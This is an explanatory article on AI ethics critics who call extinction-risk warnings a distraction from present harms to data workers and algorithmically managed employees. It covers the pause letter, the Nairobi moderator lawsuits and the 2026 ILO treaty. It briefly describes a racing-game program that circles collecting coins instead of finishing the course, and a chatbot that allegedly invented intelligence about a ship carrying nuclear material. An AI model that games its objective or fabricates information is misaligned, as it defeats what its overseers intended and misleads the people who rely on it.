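# AI ethics scholars who call existential-risk talk a distraction from worker harms

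## The 2023 statement against the pause letter

Several scholars of AI ethics argue that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) draw attention away from people whom AI companies are harming now. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender. Much of their argument concerns the workers who label and filter the data used to train AI systems, and employees whose tasks, hours and discipline depend on software. The argument reached a wide audience in March 2023, when Gebru, Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that asked AI companies to pause their most ambitious work.

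An existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's future. People who expect this usually start from an ordinary engineering problem. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want from a system, so they give it a target that stands in for it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, give the example of a program that has to maximize its score in a racing game. It may drive in circles forever, collecting coins, and never finish the course. The fear is that a far more capable system, with influence outside a game, could go wrong in the same way and that nobody could stop it.

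The worry that AI could cause human extinction is no longer fringe among AI researchers. Goudarzi (2023) reported in May that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Outsiders often call people with this worry "doomers," though many of them would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

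Gebru, Bender and their allies prioritize present harms, which are those that making and using AI already causes, such as underpaid labor, surveillance and discrimination. They argue that talk of existential risk draws attention or action away from these harms (the distraction claim).

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the Google dismissals

The four people who answered the open letter had written a paper together two years earlier. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, had grown too big. A language model learns to predict which word is likely to come next. Developers were then making each generation of models larger than the last.

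"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objected to large language models partly on environmental grounds. It cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It also questioned whether residents of the Maldives should fairly bear the effects of climate change from ever larger English models when nobody was building such models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

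"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objected to the data used to train language models. It argued that text from the internet overrepresents the views of people who already hold power, and that developers were gathering far more of it than they could ever check. It recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covered.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from a third argument, that a language model strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning." Readers supply the meaning themselves, as people do with fluent sentences, and so may trust text for which no one is accountable. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

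Data workers, the people companies pay to label, rate, filter or produce training data, do not appear in the paper's abstract or introduction. They became prominent in the authors' case later. When the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google, looked back on the paper, the first harm it named was "exploited workers filtering hateful content."

The paper is famous partly because of what happened to two of its authors, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team together. Gebru said in a December 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review that a Google vice president had told the team in November to retract the paper. She replied with a six-page document addressing the criticisms she could gather. She says she was then asked to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the authors' names. Her employment ended on December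 2. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google has insisted that she resigned. The conference accepted the paper nine days after her departure, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, and it appeared with Mitchell's name disguised as "Shmargaret Shmitchell."

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying an investigation had found breaches of its code of conduct and security policies (Fortune, 2021). In the statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents." Mitchell had already publicly criticized Google's treatment of Gebru. The dispute over the paper was about the costs and biases of large models, not extinction.

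Press reports have often confused where the four authors worked. One news story from March 2023, *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, reported that all four had been pushed out of Google and were working together at DAIR. Only Gebru and Mitchell had lost jobs at Google, and Gebru ran DAIR. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bender was at the University of Washington, the affiliation on the title slide of her talk *ChatGP-why* (2023). The fourth author, the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major, was at the same university when she co-wrote the 2021 paper.

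### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, usually called the pause letter, is an open letter dated March 22, 2023, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue.

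The letter became famous for four rhetorical questions: whether to let machines fill information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace humans, and whether to risk losing "control of our civilization." The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research. Elon Musk signed, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. FLI eventually counted more than 31,000 signatories.

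"Stochastic Parrots" was the first item in the letter's first footnote. The footnote supports the opening sentence, in which FLI wrote that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research." The 2021 paper argues that language models do not understand language at all, and that much of the danger comes from people who think they do. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that to cite someone is only to claim that they endorse that one sentence. But the paper supports only the part of FLI's sentence about risks and disputes the part about intelligence.

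Press reports about who funded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were not always accurate. Reuters first described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor." PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the foundation's 2021 gift at about $4.2 million and called it the largest listed donor. That same year, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million, roughly 160 times as much. On its *Finances* page, FLI describes Buterin as its largest donor "by far" and says he has no part in its decisions. It acknowledges that Musk funded its first AI safety grant program, but says it takes no money from big technology companies or from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed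 people at most mental work. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. None of this rules out influence by wealthy individuals, but the figures offer little support for the idea that AI companies paid for the letter.

### What the four authors wrote

Bender and Gebru criticized the letter on Twitter within days, and Bender called some of its claims "unhinged." Mitchell told Reuters that the meaning of "more powerful than GPT4" was unclear, and that the letter set out a narrative about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI." She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

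Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published their joint reply on March 31. They began by agreeing with a number of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had made such proposals themselves in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out. Fox Business drew on that phrase for its headline, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

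They then listed three harms that they said FLI had left out:

- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies;
- an explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information;
- the concentration of power in few hands, which deepens inequality.

The charge of omission is fair on the first point. FLI wrote nothing in the letter about data workers or the people whose writing and art went into the training data, and its question about automation concerned jobs that might disappear later. The charge is less fair on the other two points, because FLI did raise machine-made propaganda and wrote that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Gebru and colleagues quoted that line with approval and added that academics with close financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make the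 decisions either.

Gebru and colleagues blamed FLI's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the damage AI does today. They wrote that FLI is broadly aligned with a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans," colonize space and create trillions of digital people. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who later developed this criticism with Gebru, said longtermists had helped cause the problem they now feared by promoting AGI as a savior until billionaires and companies set out to build it.

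In a passage that the blogger Axbom reposted, the four wrote that it is dangerous to distract ourselves with "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They tied this to the 2021 argument about meaning. When people talk about "powerful digital minds," they argued, they start to treat the software as the thing that acts and lose sight of the company that made it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. This point does not depend on whether longtermism is a bad philosophy. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, a regulator who asks what the machine wanted will investigate different things from one who asks who released it and what data it was trained on.

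The rules they proposed follow from that. People should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media. Companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model designs. The company that builds a tool should have to make it safe and take responsibility for what it produces. In its summary, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* adds "preventing exploitative labor practices" to the list. The people AI affects most should also have a say, and the four named migrants at "digital border walls," artists, gig workers who struggle to pay their bills, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems.

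The statement's proposals overlap with FLI's more than the tone of either document suggests. Both groups wanted labels on synthetic media and liability for harm. Beyond that, FLI wanted governments to watch very large computing projects and pay for safety research, whereas the four wanted disclosure and protection for workers. The four also rejected the letter's hope that a pause would give society "a chance to adapt." They argued that the race to build bigger systems is a series of decisions made for profit, and that people should not have to adjust to it as if it were beyond anyone's control.

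### How FLI and the signatories answered

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). To the question of whether they were unconcerned about present harms, the staff answered "Absolutely not." They listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and effects on labor, and cited their support for the European Union's AI Act, among other measures. These are "not mutually exclusive challenges," they wrote. On the charge of hype, they said they assumed that AGI is possible and might come sooner than many had expected, but acknowledged that they might be wrong. That October, FLI and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for laws against both present harms and emerging threats.

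This is a decent answer to the accusation that FLI does not care about present harms, but a weaker one to the distraction claim, which is about what the press and lawmakers pay attention to. An organization can care about two problems and still publish a letter that draws press coverage to only one of them.

Better evidence about motives comes from the signatories themselves. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through forms. They give no exact count of those who feared extinction, but they write that "a few" shared the letter's existential focus and that a large majority did not envision its apocalyptic scenario. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at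 Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line" and had signed because AI was too important to leave to the free market. James Koppel, a software researcher and one of the few whose main worry was existential, argued that even a one percent chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

Some signed with the critics' concerns in mind. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators, and several interviewees objected to data labelers' working conditions. Struckman and Kupiec report in their shorter account for Communications of the ACM that worry about job losses was universal.

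The sample is small, includes many people from MIT, and is limited to those who chose to reply. They were also answering after weeks of public criticism, which may have made it easier to mention present harms. Still, the interviews make it hard to treat a signature on the letter as a sign of longtermism. The critics do have a point, though, because readers of the letter could not have known that Winfield was thinking about moderators. They saw a warning about nonhuman minds, and FLI's staff chose that emphasis when they wrote the letter with advice from a handful of experts.

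Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, one of the researchers in the first footnote, fits neither camp. She had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war, and she objected to the way FLI used it. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

### Four claims in one argument

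The critics' case tends to arrive in one piece, but it contains four claims:

1. AI companies, and employers who use their products, are harming workers now.
2. Talk of extinction serves the interests of AI companies and of an ideology.
3. That talk takes attention or action away from present harms.
4. The extinction risk is imaginary.

Each of the three claims can be true or false independently of the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Pay records and testimony bear on the first, whether or not anyone writes about extinction. The second is about who benefits from a warning, which settles little about whether the warning is correct. Lock makers profit from talk of burglary, for example, but burglary is still real. The third is a claim about cause and effect. Testing it would mean looking at news coverage, lawmakers' actions and public worries to see whether concern for workers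 falls as concern about extinction rises. This claim could be false even if the extinction risk isn't real, since people who become alarmed about AI for a bad reason may go on to ask good questions about it.

The 2021 paper seems to support the fourth claim more directly than the others, but only in part. If language models understand nothing, then talk of "digital minds" is misleading. But FLI has long said the danger lies in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it, and the racing program that circled for coins did not need to understand racing. A real extinction risk would not refute the third claim either, because workers can lose attention to another danger that also deserves it.

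## The worker harms the critics point to

Critics now accuse AI companies of harming both data workers and people who work under algorithmic management, including delivery drivers, warehouse staff and many others. Under algorithmic management, software assigns tasks, tracks workers, and scores or disciplines them. The two groups overlap because some companies also train AI systems on recordings of people at work.

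### How data work enters an AI system

Image labeling is the simplest case. A developer who wants a program to recognize cats collects photographs, pays people to mark the ones that show a cat, and adjusts the program until its guesses match the marks. Williams, Miceli and Gebru (2022), in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, trace today's industry to ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that researchers released in 2009. The labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks for strangers to do, often for a few cents each. In 2012 a program called AlexNet used ImageNet to identify objects far more accurately than its rivals, and demand for labels then grew.

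Filtering violent text works in a similar way. To keep a chatbot from describing torture, a developer needs people to read and mark many descriptions of torture. The developer then trains a second program on the marked passages and uses it to screen the training data or the chatbot's answers. Content moderators on social networks do much the same job. They decide which posts to take down, and those decisions also serve as training data for automatic filters.

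Other workers rate a chatbot's answers. They read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until that program scores its answers highly. Some data workers produce the data themselves. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe tasks such as uploading selfies or reading passages aloud. They also cite researchers who found people in Madagascar watching footage day and night from security cameras supposedly powered by AI.

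Workers usually get these jobs through a platform or an outsourcing firm. On a platform such as Mechanical Turk, they pick up tasks online and are paid for each one the customer accepts. Outsourcing firms hire staff to work for a client. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large Nairobi office, provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Either way, the company that trains the AI system can avoid employing the people who prepare its data.

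Paying workers only for accepted tasks leaves room for abuse. Kauffman and Hanna (2023), in *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter*, describe "mass rejections," in which a customer turns down everything workers have submitted, pays nothing and keeps the data. Krystal Kauffman is the lead organizer of Turkopticon, a platform where Mechanical Turk workers review the people who hire them. She said Amazon had not wanted to work with the group on a solution. The letter in the title came from members of Congress, who asked nine companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, about data workers' conditions.

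### The Noema essay

In October 2022, five months before the pause letter, Williams, Miceli and Gebru wrote in the magazine Noema that the idea of superintelligent machines "distracts us from the real risks to human lives." Adrienne Williams had driven deliveries for Amazon, and Milagros Miceli had studied data workers in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. Both were researchers at DAIR, Gebru's institute. A Google engineer had recently claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and the story had reached late-night television. The essay criticized such news and films like "The Terminator," since the big public warnings about extinction came later.

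Critics reported that some data workers earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Sama's moderators in Kenya, who worked for Meta, had 50 seconds to decide whether a video was violent, regardless of its length. Software timed them, and some feared losing their jobs over a few slow decisions.

The essay also reports that Amazon's delivery drivers in the United States were injured in 2020 at a rate nearly 50 percent higher than drivers at United Parcel Service (UPS). The Amazon drivers' rate rose by nearly 40 percent in 2021, to 18.3 injuries per 100 drivers. The essay explains how a tight schedule can lead to injuries. A driver may fasten and unfasten a seat belt 90 to 300 times a day. To save time, Williams and many of her colleagues buckled their belts behind their backs, so that the monitoring system registered a fastened belt while they drove without one.

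The numbers are weaker evidence about AI than the seat-belt story, which is a first-hand account of drivers taking a physical risk to keep to a schedule and satisfy a sensor at the same time. The $1.46 is the bottom of a range, and the essay gives no average hourly wage to compare it with. The comparison with UPS does not separate the effect of tracking software from the effects of training, vehicles or job security. UPS drivers also have a strong union, while Amazon's drivers work for small contractors.

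None of this shows that talk of intelligent machines hides these harms. In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, Williams and Miceli themselves wrote that labor exploitation in AI had received significant press attention that year.

### What data workers report

Miceli went on to lead the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish the results as reports, comics, films and podcasts. According to Dachwitz's *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin were among the institutions behind it. The inquiry began in 2024 and now spans nine countries.

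Many of the inquiries describe practices that wage figures don't show. Mophat Okinyi reports that in March 2024 the platform Remotasks closed thousands of accounts belonging to workers in African countries. Alexis Chávez writes about Mechanical Turk workers who receive gift cards instead of money, which ties them to Amazon, especially where the local economy is unstable. Two workers in France drew a comic about acting as human chatbots for Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan documented psychological trauma and drug dependency among Meta's moderators in Nairobi, then studied TikTok moderators in London, who described layoffs and automated replacements that did the job badly.

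The inquiries cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are, because people with a grievance are more likely to take part and several of the contributors are union organizers. The inquiries are better evidence of why people put up with the work. Roukaya al-Hammada called her report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks." Okinyi writes about people who lost data work, and he treats that loss as a harm too. A campaign that only drives bad jobs out of a country could leave workers there worse off.

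### The Nairobi lawsuits and the companies' replies

The best-documented disputes are in Kenya, where Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He said he had earned about $2.20 an hour to review posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job advertisements had not warned him. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate," according to *Kenya*, a summary of the case by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta declined to comment directly on the lawsuit but had previously said it took its responsibility to moderators seriously.

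Meta's main defense in court has been that it did not employ the moderators. Its lawyers also argued that Kenya's labor court had no power over a company based abroad. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear a case over the moderators' dismissal. Meta lost an appeal in September 2024, which cleared the way for 185 moderators to take their case to trial. By then, more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had formed Africa's first content moderators' union.

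The cases were still unresolved in 2026. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama complained to Kenya's president about being sued. Another 30 former moderators are asking Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November the Oversight Lab, which campaigns on Africa's technology sector, called for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

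Sama's later work for Meta ended in another dispute. In February 2026 workers who labeled images from Meta's smart glasses told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched users undress, go to the toilet and have sex. Less than two months later Meta canceled the contract, and Sama said 1,108 people would lose their jobs. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, Meta says Sama did not meet its standards, and Sama says nobody ever told it that. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, a petitioner in the moderators' case, believes Meta was punishing the workers for speaking out. He told the BBC that the standards Meta had in mind were "standards of secrecy." Meta has not addressed that allegation. The timing alone does not prove it, because a privacy scandal would give a company reason to drop a contractor even if it did not want to punish the workers.

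Companies that commission data work often tell critics that $2 an hour is fair pay in a country like Kenya and that paying more would disrupt the local economy. Williams and Miceli call this a myth. They point out that contractors in the United States earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work for the same client earned less than $2. The Kenyans also had to sort through descriptions of murder and child sexual abuse. Prices differ between the two countries, so the gap alone does not prove that the lower wage is unfair. Their better argument is that data workers barely earn enough to survive and can save nothing for their children's schooling, which can be true even when the wage is normal for their city.

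### Software as a supervisor

Amazon uses monitoring to set quotas for its warehouse workers. Cameras and handheld scanners track what each person does and when. Managers use data from everyone in the building to set a time for every task, and can discipline people for time spent on anything else. If the target follows the average pace, it gets harder for everyone when workers hurry to meet it.

An app called Mentor scores Amazon's delivery drivers, recording hard stops, sharp turns and speeding. Williams and Miceli report that a driver with too many infractions has to complete unpaid homework after hours. Cameras in the vans can flag a yawn. Amazon says the cameras are for safety, such as reducing distracted driving and checking seat belts. Netradyne, which makes the cameras, says it has captured a billion minutes of driving video. Recordings of drivers also help train the software that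 monitors them.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, treats such systems as a problem of power. As Vice reported, it warned in 2019 that algorithmic management was widening the imbalance between employers and workers. Its later policy proposals note that employers use software to set pay and quotas and to recommend whom to hire, promote or fire. AI Now wants laws that would rule out certain practices altogether:

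- monitoring private places, such as bathrooms and employees' cars, or monitoring people when they are off duty;
- using emotion recognition at work, which AI Now considers pseudoscience;
- "algorithmic wage discrimination," in which software uses data about workers to pay them differently;
- selling or licensing workers' data to other companies.

Many other proposals would require employers to disclose what they collect. AI Now supports disclosure but considers it insufficient. Telling a driver that software has lowered her pay doesn't restore it, and few workers have the time or training to analyze the data. Consent is also little help when a worker might lose her job for refusing.

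AI Now goes too far, though, in writing that workplace surveillance "has little to do with productivity, efficiency, or safety." Critics of quotas complain that they make people work faster, which is a kind of productivity, and a camera that catches speeding may prevent a crash. Limits are justified if the harm to workers, such as injuries and lost privacy, outweighs what the employer gains, even when the employer's reasons are true.

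Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, connect worsened jobs to the way people talk about AI. Their book "The AI Con" (2025) sets out to expose AI hype, and Bender described the effect of that hype on work in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that autumn. She said that if people are only systems for producing words, it is a small step to valuing employees by how many words they produce. She also said AI gives managers an excuse for layoffs they already wanted. Hanna pointed to Amazon's warehouses, where people pick goods among small robots. Bender considers data labor when she judges a product, and would ask about the working conditions behind even an automatic transcription tool. Her account of layoffs is plausible, but it is a claim about motives, and an interview is little evidence of how many employers act that way.

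Management by software is also spreading to professional work. In April 2026 AI Now published a report on apps that hire nurses by the shift, where algorithms help set pay and decide whose account to close.

### The 2026 treaty

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards, adopted its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). Human Rights Watch reported in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) that the vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and that the treaty covers online work such as data labeling and content moderation. Bot Populi reported that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and that those of India, Japan and the United Kingdom were among fourteen that abstained. The treaty takes effect a year after two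 countries ratify it and binds only the countries that do.

The treaty is milder than AI Now's proposals. Platforms would have to tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them, explain in writing any significant decision that hurts them, and review account closures on request, with some human involvement. That would help workers like those at Remotasks, but it is largely transparency of the kind AI Now considers insufficient, and the treaty bans no technology outright. It guarantees the minimum wage only to platform workers who count as employees, while governments need only consider it for the self-employed. Office moderators at a firm like Sama may not benefit, because the treaty applies to companies that organize work through automated decision-making.

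### Would ending exploitation slow harmful AI?

Williams and colleagues also argued that harmful technologies would spread more slowly if companies could not exploit labor, because building them so fast would no longer be profitable.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies rely on 100,000 data workers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Paying each of them $2 an hour more would double the wage of someone who now earns $2, and it would cost the companies $400 million a year. Hanna told KQED in autumn 2025 that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending "hundreds of billions of dollars," much of it on data centers. She gave no exact total or period. Even if the sum was only $200 billion, spread over four years, the raise would add less than one percent to the companies' annual spending.

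Raising pay to the $15 an hour that American contractors earned would cost $2.6 billion a year, or about five percent of the same low estimate. The increase might strain small startups, and it would strain outsourcing firms that could not pass it on. If there were a million full-time data workers, the raise would cost ten times as much and might change some plans. With numbers close to those in the example, though, large companies could pay decent wages and keep building. That weakens the essay's claim about speed but makes low pay harder to excuse.

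The power to refuse work could do more, because a company short of willing workers cannot always attract them with a small raise. The essay mainly proposes supporting organizing across borders, and it gives an example of what employers fear. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers at Amazon's headquarters, had helped lead a climate campaign among office staff. Amazon disciplined them for that, but fired them only after their group invited colleagues to hear warehouse workers describe conditions early in the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled.

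But refusing work in one place may only move it elsewhere. The dismissed moderators in Nairobi allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Remotasks was able to close accounts in several countries at once. The ILO treaty would let platform workers leave a situation they reasonably believe is an "imminent and serious danger" to their own life or health. It is unclear whether months of watching violent videos would qualify, and the clause gives no right to refuse a task because the finished system might hurt someone else.

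Refusing the work would not necessarily stop the systems that ought to be stopped, either. Developers also use moderators' decisions to train the filters that catch hate speech and descriptions of child abuse. If enough people turned that work down, a careful developer might delay its chatbot, but a careless one could release its own with a worse filter.

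## Who gains from talk of extinction: company power and the TESCREAL critique

Critics explain the persistence of extinction talk in two ways. The first is that it benefits AI companies, because a company whose product might end the world seems worth investing in and worth consulting about regulation. The second is that many people who talk this way are sincere, because they belong to movements that have long expected machines to transform or destroy humanity. Gebru uses both explanations, sometimes in the same interview, but they predict different behavior, since only sincere believers would keep repeating the warning if it lost them money.

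### Whittaker on whose existence counts

The argument that AI companies gain from talk of extinction owes much to Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. She thinks the important fact about AI is who owns it. Whittaker spent 13 years at Google and helped lead employee protests against its AI work for the American military. She quit in 2019, accusing the company of retaliation, which Google denied. According to Time's *Meredith Whittaker*, she had realized while working there that AI relied on amounts of data and computing power that only the richest technology companies could get.

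In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google and warned that AI might learn to destroy humanity. He told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, calling his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and saying he had not supported Gebru, Mitchell or the employees who organized against the military contract. She took his remark to mean that harm to Black people, disabled people and precarious workers was not existential to him, whereas a superintelligent machine would threaten the position of men like him. Her complaint that he didn't support his colleagues may be fair, but he could still be right about the danger.

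Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces a more careful version from Whittaker's interview with Slate. She said that low-wage workers and people in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe are already at risk, and that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then. This objection works well against anyone who ranks harms by whether they reach the rich, but less well against the warning itself, because Hinton was not asking anyone to wait and extinction would kill low-wage workers too.

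When Fast Company asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, Whittaker said she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness," and added, "We can still unplug the servers." The second reply is better, because the fear of extinction does not depend on AI being conscious. But the reply assumes that people will notice the problem in time and that the servers' owners will agree to switch them off. Whittaker's own account of corporate power gives some reason to doubt that the owners would agree.

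Whittaker told the Observer in June 2023, shortly after the heads of several AI companies had signed the extinction statement, that these were the people who could pause AI if they wanted to. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone only loses its customers to a rival. That may be true, but it is a reason for the company to support a law that binds its rivals too, and it is public record who supported such laws. Whittaker expected little from rules that the industry helped to write. In an interview with the Thomson Reuters Foundation (Malay Mail, 2023), she said that meaningful regulation would come from "the people who are most at risk of harm," and she put her hopes in privacy laws and labor organizing.

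Whittaker's view of extinction has not changed since. Mohan (2026), in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*, reports that she told the BBC in October that such warnings had no scientific basis and that the real risk was careless use. She cited a CNN report about a chatbot used by American intelligence services. The chatbot had allegedly invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and the United States had prepared a military response. Whittaker said a system that does this cannot be superintelligent. That is a fair description of the chatbot, but people who fear superintelligence are mostly talking about later systems. The example also fits poorly with her wish for less talk of catastrophe, because on her account a software error nearly started a war between two nuclear powers, which could kill a great many people.

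### AGI as a reason to keep spending

In The Washington Post's *The Futurist Summit* (2023), Whittaker described how hype makes money. Venture capitalists profit when a start-up is sold or goes public, so they need "people believing it works long enough" for one of those to happen. Bender applies the same reasoning to fear. She told the BBC in May 2026 that when AI companies market their products as a possible danger to humanity, it is "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

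The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, made this argument at length in its 2025 report on AI and power. Its researchers called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments," because if a machine will soon solve everything, almost any harm done in building it looks acceptable. Their example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, reasoning that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. The researchers also argue that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse to put off dealing with existing AI, and that it pushes aside people such as nurses, who know how a hospital works, in favor of people who know how the software works.

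AI Now also points out that companies have improved AI largely by adding data and computing power, and that a handful of firms already control both. A promise that more of the same will produce AGI therefore sends investors to those firms. The researchers cite a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as a system able to make $100 billion in profits. They also cite the failed Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the hope of general advances in AI.

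AI Now argues that warnings about AI "often have the same effect" as promises about it. It says they make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. The researchers compare this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more people to it.

This part of the argument is weaker. AI Now doesn't measure how many customers or investors the warnings attract, and better products would attract them too. To argue that AGI is a myth, it cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. AI systems have become far more capable since then. Not all the policies that follow from the warnings help the industry, either. Export controls on advanced chips cost Nvidia, the largest maker of them, sales in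 China. AI Now's account of the history is better supported. When OpenAI's founders introduced the company in 2015, they wrote that human-level AI could benefit society enormously or damage it just as much, so the fear and the ambition were both present from the beginning.

In chapter six of "The AI Con," quoted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), Bender and Hanna call doomers and boosters (people who promote AI) "two sides of the same coin." Both groups, they argue, believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right." Lennard (2026) similarly complained that September, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers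 and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

The coin metaphor fits a chief executive who warns about AGI while building it, but not Connor Leahy, the director of the campaign group ControlAI, who told Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence." People do not usually campaign to outlaw something they consider inevitable. Democracy Now! also reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the American government in 2026 to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. If the government agreed, many of those employees would be helping to slow down their own companies.

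A New York City Council hearing in October 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings of doom are mainly a sales pitch. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former insiders from AI companies warned of losing control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. Companies that used fear to sell products would have had reason to stress the risk there. The former insiders may still own shares or have reputations to build, so they are not necessarily disinterested, but they are no longer paid to sell the companies' products.

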